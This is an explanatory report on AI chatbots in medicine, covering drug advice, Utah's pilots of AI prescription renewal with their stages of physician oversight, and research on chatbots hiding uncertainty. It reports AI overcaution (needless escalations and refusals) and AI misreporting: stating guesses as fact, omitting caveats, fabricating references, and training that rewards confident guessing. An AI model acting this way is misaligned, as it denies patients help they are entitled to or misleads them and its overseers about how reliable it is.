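When a patient asks "I missed a pill, should I take two?", a chatbot can ask which drug it is and repeat the instruction in the manufacturer's leaflet, which usually covers the question. This doesn't require the chatbot to choose a dose, although the question sounds like a request for one and a cautious developer might have the chatbot refuse to answer. The answer depends on the drug. Someone who has missed one combined contraceptive pill should take it as soon as she remembers, even if that means taking two pills in one day. Someone who has missed a dose of apixaban, a blood thinner, should take it later the same day but never take a double dose.

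A chatbot starts choosing a dose when the answer depends on the patient as well as the drug. Perhaps she has missed four pills, or vomited after the last one, or takes a reduced dose because she has kidney disease. Some leaflets cover some of these situations. If hers doesn't, the chatbot should send her to a pharmacist, who can usually answer within minutes. This is much better than telling her to ask her doctor.

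Stopping a medicine is also a dosing decision, since it changes the dose to zero, and it can be dangerous. Stopping apixaban raises the risk of a stroke, stopping paroxetine suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms, and someone who stops prednisone after taking it for months may not make enough of their own steroid hormones. A chatbot that tells a patient they can stop a medicine therefore breaks the rule in nearly every case.

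Advice to keep taking a drug can be just as harmful. If a man's lips and tongue swell up after he takes lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, "don't stop without talking to your doctor" is terrible advice, because he needs to stop taking it and get emergency care. As with diagnosis, the rule needs an exception for emergencies. Refusing to answer can also do harm, because a patient who gets no answer will probably keep taking the drug.

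### How bad drug advice causes harm

A wrong dose is the most obvious danger. A missed interaction is harder to spot because each drug may be fine by itself. Ibuprofen, for example, is reasonable for a sore knee, but not for someone taking apixaban, since both drugs increase the risk of bleeding. Side effects can also build up when nobody checks for them. Drug Topics (2026) quotes the objection that software renewing lisinopril can't take the patient's blood pressure, whereas a pharmacist can. A patient may also keep taking a drug that a doctor would have changed or stopped.

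The best-known injury linked to a chatbot's advice about a substance involved none of these routes. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced his table salt with sodium bromide, which he bought online and used for three months. He arrived at hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and began to hallucinate. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre; the normal maximum is 7.3. He spent three weeks in hospital and recovered.

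The doctors never saw the conversation, so they don't know what he asked, whether he mentioned eating bromide, or whether the reply included a warning. He told them only that he had read that bromide could replace chloride. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. It added that context matters, but it gave no specific health warning and didn't ask why they wanted to know. Their test shows that such a reply was possible but doesn't establish that he received one, and the model is several generations old.

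The case is also a problem for a rule that bans only personalised advice. "Bromide can replace chloride" is true in some chemical uses, such as cleaning, so it would pass the leaflet test. A ban on naming drugs or doses probably wouldn't have stopped it either. It might have helped if the chatbot had asked the man what he wanted the substitute for.

Going without a drug can also harm a patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) cites estimates that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Many of those people had the pills and didn't take them, so easier renewals could have helped only some of them. But a lapsed prescription is a medical problem for a patient with high blood pressure, and Utah has allowed software to address lapses of this kind.

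### How Utah's automated renewals work

Doctronic, which runs a health chatbot and a video-visit service, launched the first state-approved program for AI prescription renewals in January 2026. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which, despite its title, the parties signed in October 2025. The office runs a regulatory sandbox, in which the state waives particular rules for one company for a limited time and collects data on the results.

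A patient must first acknowledge a notice explaining that they are dealing with generative AI, how the company will use their data and where to complain. The renewal then proceeds in six steps:

1. *Identity.* An outside verification company confirms who the patient is. According to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026), patients also confirm that they are in Utah, upload an ID and a selfie, and pay a $4 fee.
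2. *Photo of the label.* The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old prescription label. The software reads the drug, dose and instructions, and checks that the name matches the ID. If it can't, it ends the request and gives an address for technical help.
3. *Pharmacy records.* The software queries Surescripts, a network that holds records of prescriptions. If it finds a more recent prescription with a different dose or schedule, it escalates the case to a clinician.
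4. *Medical history.* The chatbot asks about eight things: the exact drug and how the patient takes it, the condition it is for, whether it is working, side effects, other medicines and supplements, recent illnesses and lab tests, allergies, and symptoms related to the drug or the condition.
5. *Decision.* The software applies clinical guidelines to the answers. If it approves the renewal, the prescription goes to the patient's pharmacy for 30, 60 or 90 days, labelled as coming from an AI system.
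6. *Escalation.* A physician takes over any case that is complex, contradictory or outside the guidelines. The patient can ask for a physician at any point, and so can the pharmacist who receives the prescription.

The pharmacy record and the photo protect against mistakes about which drug the patient takes, but much less against changes in the patient. Most of the eight-part history depends on what the patient remembers and chooses to type, the same weakness that Bean and colleagues found in conversations about symptoms. But a patient renewing a familiar drug at least knows its name and why they take it.

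The original agreement limits the software to a fixed list of 192 drugs. The list includes vitamin E, paracetamol, antidepressants, inhalers, contraceptives and blood thinners. It excludes controlled substances, which are drugs such as opioids that the law restricts because of the risk of abuse. The software may not start a prescription or change a dose. It couldn't help the woman with the urinary symptoms, because she needs a new prescription and the list has no antibiotics for a bladder infection.

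The agreement also reduces supervision in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a Utah-licensed physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, which amounts to clinician sign-off. For the next 1,000, the software sends each prescription directly to the pharmacy and a physician reviews it afterwards. After that, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month.

Reviewing a case after the prescription is issued can catch a mistake before the patient has taken many pills, but only if the review happens quickly. The state has since specified that phase-two reviews must take place soon after the prescription. Sources differ on how many cases will be reviewed. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases in phase two, while the agreement requires it to check all of them.

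Doctronic's application offered little direct evidence that its software could handle prescription renewals. It cited a comparison with clinicians in 500 urgent-care video visits, in which the software's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Two of the company's founders co-wrote that comparison, and it tested the software on new complaints. Renewals require noticing when a long-standing treatment has stopped being suitable, which is a different problem.

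### The first five months

In May, the state published results from the first five months. Fierce Healthcare and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* report the same main figures from the state's data sheet. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a lab result, before approving the other 9%. After a second physician reviewed that 9%, the share of recommended renewals approved by at least one physician rose to 97%.

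For every 100 requests, that works out as follows:

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| Software recommended renewal and the first physician agreed | about 66 |
| First physician wanted more information, but the second approved | about 4 |
| Software recommended renewal and neither physician approved | about 2 |
| Software escalated and the physician thought it right to do so | about 19 |
| Software escalated and the physician thought it too cautious | about 9 |

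In the physicians' view, the software erred far more often by being too careful than by being too lax. That is the better way for a new system to err, and the state welcomes it in its data sheet. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the software to approve more. Tuning would help some of the 9 patients who waited unnecessarily, but it might also add to the 2 cases in which the software was too lax.

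The 97% agreement rate is weaker evidence than it looks. A second physician re-examined only the cases the first one doubted, so the second opinion could raise the rate but not lower it. Another physician might well have questioned some of the 66 approvals too. The two physicians often disagreed about the doubtful cases, which suggests that agreement with one doctor isn't a very precise measure of whether a renewal is right.

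The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has commissioned an independent review. They also judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new diagnosis and the chatbot didn't ask about it, the physician would see a history without it and approve the renewal, and the case would count as agreement. Neither account gives the number of requests behind the percentages, though Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small.

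About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that neither the company nor the public had told the office of any serious safety incident, though a few hundred cases can't rule out rare harms. The worst disagreements between the software and its reviewers carried a "minor-to-moderate" risk. An outside security test found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office had no robust evidence of benefit yet, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. It had only anecdotes about round-the-clock service, help in several languages and, in some cases, more thorough medical histories.

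### The demand for suspension and the state's reply

In a letter of 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked for the pilot's immediate suspension. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. On medical grounds, the members argued that every refill is a chance for a clinician to adjust the dose, look for side effects and new interactions, and make sure the drug still works. Without this reassessment, they warned, patients may spend months or years on outdated treatment.

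The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the directors of the licensing division and the AI office pointed out that a physician was still reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. They added that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, that the software does the kind of reassessment the board described, and that patients must still see a clinician regularly. The directors could also cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks.

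This is a good answer for phase one, because a patient whose renewal is assessed by both software and a doctor is probably no worse off than one whose doctor approves it alone. It is much weaker for the later phases, which are the purpose of the program. In a June letter to the board about those phases, the American College of Physicians (2026) argued that agreement rates don't by themselves show that the software is safe to use alone, and that a proper evaluation would also look for problems the software misses and patients it wrongly refuses. The college urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence showed that they were safe.

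The college also raised automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too readily. A reviewer inclined to accept the software's suggestion protects patients less during phase one of the pilot and inflates the agreement rate that the state uses to decide whether phase two is safe.

The state's strongest argument is that ordinary renewals are often much less careful than the reassessment the board described. In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy noted that covering clinicians frequently work through queues of refill requests with little individual review. Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval. Telehealth doctors renew prescriptions for patients whose records they have never seen. If the software takes a fuller history than a doctor clearing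 a queue, replacing the doctor might make renewals safer.

The office also explained the limits of this argument. A pharmacist can see the patient and may know them, and an emergency doctor can examine them. Doctronic serves patients with long-term illness, for whom past records matter most. A pharmacy record shows which drugs a patient collected, but it doesn't reliably show falling kidney function, a pregnancy, a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder in someone taking an antidepressant, or a doctor's instruction to stop taking a drug.

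In the memorandum, the office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's medical record or, failing that, to provide a free video appointment. It rejected this because 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and a strict requirement might shut out the people whom the pilot could help most. It recommended instead that Doctronic encourage patients to accept one or the other, and record the reason if they decline. That is a reasonable compromise for most of the list, though the software has only the patient's word for what has changed in the cases where a record would help most.

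The office defended the compromise partly by saying that the drug list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. This seems inconsistent with the list, which includes metformin, levothyroxine and chlorthalidone. Doctors normally check kidney function in patients on metformin and thyroid levels in patients on levothyroxine. The same memorandum proposed that patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, have a blood test on file within 30 days of their first refill and see a physician by day 90.

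Its other proposals were also aimed at particular drugs:

- Flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, should come off the list.
- Before each refill of apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, the software should ask about bleeding, signs of a bleed in the brain, interacting drugs and planned procedures, and any "yes" should go to a physician.
- Patients on those three drugs should see a physician at about day 90, then have a review twice a year, with up-to-date lab results on file before each release.
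- The software should never renew a short, tapering course of steroids, and anyone on long-term prednisone should see a physician at day 60 and every three months after that.

These changes answer much of the board's medical objection for the riskiest drugs, because they bring a clinician back in when something is likely to have changed. They also suggest that the medical board was right to complain about being left out. The office wrote that public comments from members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had prompted its review of these drugs. Perrone (2026) reports in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that the five-member board overseeing the program consisted of AI specialists, none of them a doctor. The state has since set up a joint working group with the medical board.

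Supporters see this sort of correction as the reason to run a pilot. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, argues in *Utah Shows How States Should Regulate AI in Healthcare* (2026) that testing a different workflow under supervision lets a state learn which steps in a renewal protect patients and which only add delay, information that a flat ban would not produce.

### Who answers for a bad renewal

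A licensed physician's name appears on every renewal, which the state presents as a guarantee of accountability, but the October 2025 agreement limits that accountability. The licensing division won't discipline a Doctronic physician merely for being the named prescriber of a renewal that the software handled, as long as the physician had no direct contact with the patient or another provider. That may be fair to a physician who might never have seen the case, but it means the named prescriber isn't the person who made the decision.

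An injured patient can still sue. However, the office found that Doctronic had stated in its terms of service that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and had capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now states in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that companies in the program may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must insure themselves against it or set aside their own funds.

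### Legion Health's stricter terms

Utah's agreement with Legion Health, a psychiatric care company, covers far fewer drugs and specifies much more precisely what the software must do. According to a summary by the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion's software may renew only maintenance psychiatric drugs, such as SSRIs, a common type of antidepressant. It can't renew benzodiazepines or antipsychotics, change a dose, or start a patient on a new drug. It must hand the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients* adds that patients must be stable, have a treatment plan with a psychiatrist, and have had no psychiatric hospital stay in the past year.

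Physicians must also agree with more than 98% of Legion's first 250 decisions before it can stop seeking their approval in advance, and with more than 99% of the next 1,000 before it moves to monthly sampling. That allows four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. Doctronic's original agreement lists how often physicians agree with its decisions as something to measure but sets no pass mark. Doctronic's reported 91% would fail Legion's test, and so would the more generous 97%, assuming that both companies count disagreements in the same way.

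The contrast is odd because both companies' lists include the SSRI sertraline. A woman who left a psychiatric hospital three months ago could not renew it through Legion. Doctronic's agreement has no equivalent exclusion, only a general instruction to escalate when a patient's condition suggests a problem with the drug, so whether a physician sees her request could depend on which website she chose.

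A company can reach a high pass mark by escalating every case that is even slightly difficult. The physicians would then agree with nearly everything the software approved, but many patients would still have to wait for a human. The escalation rate is therefore worth publishing alongside the agreement rate, as Utah did for Doctronic.

### From renewals to first prescriptions

Seven months into the pilot, Doctronic was still in phase one, and the state had made that phase harder to leave. Originally Doctronic could advance after 250 patients in total, but the office's updated terms require 250 prescriptions within each group of medicines, and only that group then advances. This is a clear improvement, because under the old rule 250 smooth renewals of blood pressure tablets could have allowed the software to send out renewals of blood thinners before a physician had checked them. The office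 has also removed flecainide and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills, from the list.

Doctronic's first term ran until October 2026. According to the office's published answers, any extension requires a new decision. The answers list Doctronic among the refill pilots but don't record whether the office granted an extension.

In October the state expanded the program with three pilots, for acne treatment, prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). August AI runs the refill pilot and Expect Fitness runs the pelvic floor one. Nolla Health's acne pilot goes furthest, as it is the first in Utah whose software may diagnose a kind of condition and issue the initial prescription for it (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). The service starts at $4.99 a month.

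| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software may do | Renew | Renew | Diagnose mild acne and start treatment |
| Drugs | About 190 common medicines | Maintenance psychiatric drugs | Low-risk drugs applied to the skin |
| Review before issue | 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines | First 250 requests | Every prescription in the first stage, by two physicians |
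| Agreement needed to advance | No figure in the original agreement | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95%, with no missed hard stops |
| Final stage | 5–10% reviewed monthly | Random monthly sample | At least 10% reviewed monthly |

A hard stop is a condition that forces the software to block the request or pass it to a human. Nolla's hard stops include being under 18, being pregnant or breastfeeding, and having severe acne. Its software can't prescribe anything taken by mouth, including isotretinoin, a strong acne drug that causes birth defects.

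Utah allowed software to start patients on new drugs within a year of the first automated renewals. Starting a drug is normally a bigger decision than renewing one, but the risk depends at least as much on the drug. If Nolla's software wrongly prescribes an azelaic acid cream, the likely results are irritated skin and some wasted money, and the patient will notice both. If Doctronic's software wrongly renews apixaban for someone with a stomach ulcer, the patient might bleed to death. A rule that forbids all new prescriptions and allows all renewals would forbid the safer of these two prescriptions and allow the more dangerous one.

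All three October pilots could eventually operate without a person reviewing each case, according to Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (2026). Federal law is a separate obstacle, but the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the Food and Drug Administration has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene in Utah's refill program.

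Utah is considering permanent rules. On 24 November, its AI office published draft legislation that would classify clinical software by what it does before a clinician decides, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). The draft defines meaningful review as a licensed provider evaluating "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient. A Doctronic physician's review of each case could meet that definition in phase one but not in phase two, when the pharmacy would already have the prescription.

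## Hiding uncertainty: confident wording, missing caveats and empty disclaimers

A chatbot hides uncertainty when its wording is more confident than it should be, given what the patient has reported, what medical research has established, and how often the model is right about similar questions. Patients have to judge how far to trust a particular answer mostly from its wording, even if Utah has authorised the software to renew a prescription or diagnose acne.

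### Four ways to hide a doubt

If a chatbot tells the woman with burning urination and an aching back "You have a bladder infection", it states a guess as a fact. Burning alone usually means a bladder infection, but her backache makes a kidney infection a serious possibility, which the chatbot ignores.

A chatbot can also mislead a patient by not mentioning that it never asked for key information. Suppose it tells her, "Infections like this usually clear up within days of starting antibiotics," without having asked about fever or pregnancy. The statement may be true, but she would naturally assume that the chatbot had checked whether it applied to her. The editorial *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026) describes chatbots that suggested heartburn was probably harmless without considering the patient's history.

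A chatbot can also hide uncertainty by presenting disputed evidence as settled. For example, it might tell a patient that "cranberry juice will stop this coming back", even though trials of cranberry products have given conflicting results.

The last way to hide uncertainty is to invent a source. Early chatbots often did this. *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content* found in 2023 that 47% of the references ChatGPT supplied did not exist. Chatbots that search the web can now link to real pages, but those pages may not support the claim. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes earlier experimental evidence that citations can raise readers' trust even when the support is weak.

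Adding "probably" is enough only when the chatbot is guessing. In the other cases, it has to ask the missing question, describe the disagreement, or check the source and drop it if it proves unreliable.

An honest mistake is different from all four. A chatbot that says "this is most likely a bladder infection, but I can't rule out a kidney infection" has not broken the rule against hiding uncertainty, even if the kidneys turn out to be infected. Saying "your kidneys are fine" on the same evidence would break the rule, whether or not it was true.

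A general disclaimer doesn't fix any of these faults. "AI can make mistakes" appears under every answer, good or bad, so readers can't use it to judge whether a particular answer is reliable. The same is true of the notices some laws require to inform people that they are talking to software.

### How to measure overconfidence

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain it in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* with the example of a weather forecaster. The forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. Calibration can only be judged over many answers, so one wet day after a 10% forecast doesn't show that the forecaster is poorly calibrated.

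The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into groups by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here *n* is the number of answers, *M* is the number of groups, and |*B*ₘ| is the number of answers in group *m*. The terms acc and conf are the group's accuracy and average confidence. Studies often use ten groups, but three are enough to show the arithmetic for 100 invented answers:

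| Average stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 34 | 85% | 10 points | 4.0 |
| 75% | 40 | 28 | 70% | 5 points | 2.0 |
| 55% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 5 points | 1.0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **74** | | | **ECE = 7.0 points** |

The model's stated confidence is too high in the top two groups and slightly too low in the bottom one. The formula ignores the direction of each gap, so the bottom group's gap adds to the error instead of cancelling some of it. For a patient, the top row matters most. A model that is 95% reliable would get 2 of those 40 answers wrong, but this one got 6 wrong. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) counts such cases separately as an "unsafe confident error rate", the share of all answers that are wrong and above a chosen confidence level. With the level set at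 90%, the rate here is 6%.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee that the stated confidence is useful. Suppose a model attached "74% sure" to each of these 100 answers. Its ECE would be zero, but a patient couldn't tell the 74 good answers from the 26 bad ones. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) makes the same point with two open-weight models (ones anybody can download) that were strongly overconfident on medical exam questions. Adjusting the temperature, a single number that controls how sharply a model favours its top choice, removed most of the calibration error, but it can't make the top choice more likely to be right.

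The same study tested conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of answers guaranteed to contain the right one at a chosen rate. The guarantee held every time, but the sets were informative only when the underlying model was accurate, because a weak model can meet the guarantee by including nearly every option.

### Why training can reward a guess

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". Under that rule a model scores best by always guessing, because even a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave partial credit at best. Developers compete on these scores, so they have a reason to build models that state guesses as fact.

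Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*, and then deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. "I don't know" still scores zero. A model whose answer has probability *p* of being right can then expect to score

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the preprint misprints it as 2). An answer held at 60% confidence then scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain.

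| Chance of being right | Average score with no penalty | Average score with a penalty of 3 | Best choice with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 | Abstain |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | Either |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | Answer |

Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to match penalties to real harms, which vary too much between uses. But the formula shows how much the threshold for a medical answer should depend on the stakes. If wrongly reassuring a patient is 99 times as bad as rightly reassuring one is good, the chatbot should reassure only when it is more than 99% sure. The chatbot in the earlier example of 1,000 users cleared 884 people and was right about 882 of them, or 99.8%, so it would meet this threshold. If a wrong reassurance were 999 times as bad, the threshold would be 99.9% and the chatbot would not meet it.

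The rule also treats abstaining as harmless, but getting no advice could harm someone with chest pain. The chatbot should decline to name the cause and still tell the person to call an ambulance.

Developers commonly train models on human ratings of replies, which makes the problem worse. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. The model then learns to sound sure. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before this training and worse calibration after it.

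Developers can reward calibration directly. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) combines the usual reward for a correct answer with one based on the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the reward is one point for a correct answer minus the Brier score, an answer with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.36 on average when the model states 60% confidence, but only 0.20 when it claims certainty. Deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated, but it scores zero, which is still less than an honest attempt.

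### Noticing what the patient hasn't said

Unlike exam questions, patients usually don't supply all the facts. In medicine, the "inference gap" is the difference between what a clinician knows and what they need to know to make a decision about a particular patient, according to *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026). A model has to recognise this gap before it can ask a question to close it.

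Tahermazandarani and colleagues tested five models on 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They first added warnings to the questions, the strongest of which said that the information might be insufficient for a definite diagnosis. GPT-5's accuracy stayed between 82% and 84%, and it was slightly underconfident. GPT-4o and its smaller version were overconfident. The team then replaced the right answer in each list of options with "insufficient information". Some models chose that option, while others kept picking wrong answers with high confidence.

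Neither test is much like a conversation with a patient. The warnings were untrue, since the questions still contained everything needed to answer them, so a model could reasonably ignore the warnings. Deleting the right option didn't remove any facts about the patient. Still, the results show that overconfidence varies a lot between models, and that the newest of the five, now more than a year old, was the least overconfident.

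*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) used a test closer to practice. It cut the latter half of the patient's final message in 50 health conversations, so that important details were missing. A model passed if it acknowledged the gap, qualified its answer or asked a question, and failed if it gave a definitive answer as though nothing were missing. How safe the models appeared depended partly on who graded them, so no single failure rate should be taken too literally.

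A fairly simple remedy is to ask the user for missing information. In *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries*, Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues (2026) placed a second program between the user and the chatbot to identify what was missing and ask about it. They tested it with five models on 1,034 questions about symptoms and 487 about whether a food was safe for the person asking, and concluded that it can improve health chatbots substantially. Similarly, in the experiment by Breda and colleagues, chatbots that interviewed users first were more accurate than one that let the user lead. When questions can't supply the missing information, the chatbot needs somewhere to send the patient. For software that scores psychiatric symptoms, Paulus and colleagues recommend abstaining when the evidence is insufficient and triggering a clinician's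 review or a structured set of follow-up questions.

### The disappearing disclaimer

Two studies of disclaimers seem to contradict each other. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked models released between 2022 and 2025 each of 500 common medical questions three times. The share of replies with a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 0.97% for the 2025 models. Reis and colleagues found that 97% of replies told the person to consult a professional.

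The two studies' results differ mainly because they measured different things. Sharma and colleagues counted only statements about the model's own limits, such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice", and deliberately excluded "see your doctor". Reis and colleagues counted referrals. Grok 3, which was in both studies, gave no disclaimers in the first but an explicit or urgent referral in 89% of replies in the second. The questions also differed, since Sharma and colleagues used short search queries and Reis and colleagues used patients' own accounts of undiagnosed symptoms.

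The decline is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the later figures combine models from companies with very different disclaimer rates. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash included a disclaimer in 57% of replies and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2.5%. The disclaimers were also badly distributed from the start. GPT-3.5 Turbo attached one to 81% of its answers on mental health but only 0.3% of its answers on drug safety and interactions, where a wrong answer can do harm within hours.

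Sharma and colleagues want every medical reply to include a disclaimer adapted to the seriousness of the case. The adaptation seems to be the valuable part. In the study by Reis and colleagues, most models recommended a doctor even for complaints where raters thought online advice was enough at first, so patients could learn very little from the recommendation itself and more from its urgency. Of the 213 replies that urged immediate care, only 15 went to low-urgency cases, and only 4 of the 160 replies to high-urgency cases lacked a clear instruction to see a professional.

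### What readers make of confidence

Wording would matter less if patients could spot bad advice themselves. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested whether they can in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), which *NEJM AI* published the following year as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*. The researchers had GPT-3 answer 150 questions that patients had posted on a site where doctors reply. Four physicians rated 56% of the AI answers as high in accuracy and 44% as low. Three groups of about 100 people then read a mixture of AI and doctors' answers.

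One group tried to say which answers came from a doctor and did no better than a coin toss. Another group, who didn't know the sources, rated each answer from 1 to 5:

| | Doctors' answers | Accurate AI answers | Inaccurate AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

The inaccurate AI answers scored about as well as the doctors' on both questions, with no significant difference. The final group saw answers labelled with a source, and trusted the accurate AI answers more when they were labelled "doctor".

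The study has some weaknesses. An answer counted as inaccurate if most of the physicians rated it "maybe" or worse, so some of these answers were doubtful rather than wrong. The doctors' replies were quick forum posts, which readers found harder to understand. Participants only imagined being the patient, and the model, GPT-3, is very old. A newer model would give fewer bad answers, but there is no reason to think the remaining bad answers would be easier to spot.

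Denecke and Gabarron (2026) got a more hopeful result in *But it sounded confident*. They showed 115 people 15 chatbot replies about chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and a child's fever. Trust was about two points lower, on a seven-point scale, when the advice was wrong. But some of the errors were glaring. In one reply, the chatbot said "Heartburn is never dangerous", told the user to ignore it, and then added that this was no substitute for a professional opinion. People probably catch absurd advice like this but miss plausible mistakes. Even in this study, 36% of participants accepted a reply that attributed a headache with disturbed vision to eye strain or dehydration.

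That reply began with "probably", but tentative wording made little difference to how confident replies sounded. Accurate replies scored an average of 5.4 out of 7 for sounding confident when the wording was firm and 5.3 when it was tentative. Inaccurate ones scored about 4 either way. Participants seem to have judged how confident a reply sounded by whether they agreed with it. Disclaimers had no consistent effect on whether people would seek a second opinion. The researchers didn't vary accuracy, tone and disclaimers independently, and they judged accuracy themselves, so these patterns are only suggestive.

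Stronger wording changes what readers think, but it doesn't always help them. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier work in which hedging made users less confident and less likely to accept a model's answers, but no more accurate. They rejected good answers along with bad ones. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which users overestimated the accuracy of the models' standard explanations. Longer explanations made users more confident even when the extra length added no accuracy. When the researchers matched the wording to the model's internal confidence, users' estimates became more realistic, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The results probably differ because the matched wording varied with the chance of error.

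A detailed general warning has the same limitation as blanket hedging. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 500 American adults to see either the one-line disclaimer "AI can make mistakes" or a series of cards explaining the risks of language models, with examples of bad health conversations. The cards lowered trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, and cards about health risks lowered it more than general ones. But they did not significantly change participants' confidence about when to rely on AI (3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without). People who knew more about AI became more confident in that decision, while those who least enjoy analytical thinking became less confident. The cards also shifted people's preferences towards ordinary web search for medical questions, but did not change their preference for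 chatbots as emotional company.

All of this evidence concerns ratings, intentions or test questions, and none of the experiments followed real patients to see whether better wording of uncertainty got them to a doctor sooner. There is also little research on the wording itself. A 2026 review, *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, found only three papers that tested how AI systems express confidence, one of which used numerical scores.

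### Does admitting doubt frighten people, or bore them?

One objection to admitting uncertainty is that it causes anxiety. A list of conditions the chatbot can't exclude may not help a frightened person. Some comments in Denecke and Gabarron's survey suggested that words like "probably" and "maybe" reduced people's confidence, and that people want certainty about their health.

The best counter-evidence comes from a randomised trial in surgical care, *Patient‐Centred Communication About AI‐Related Information in Perioperative Care*. Some patients received a structured explanation of AI-related information, including that it could be general or uncertain and that professionals remained responsible for interpreting it. Compared with patients who received supportive conversation instead, they ended up less uncertain about the information and trusted their clinical team more. Members of the public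 who advised the researchers said that uncertainty provokes anxiety when nobody explains it. But these patients had a surgical team to rely on. A consumer chatbot can explain uncertainty just as well, but it can't promise that a professional will deal with it, though it can at least tell the person how to reach one.

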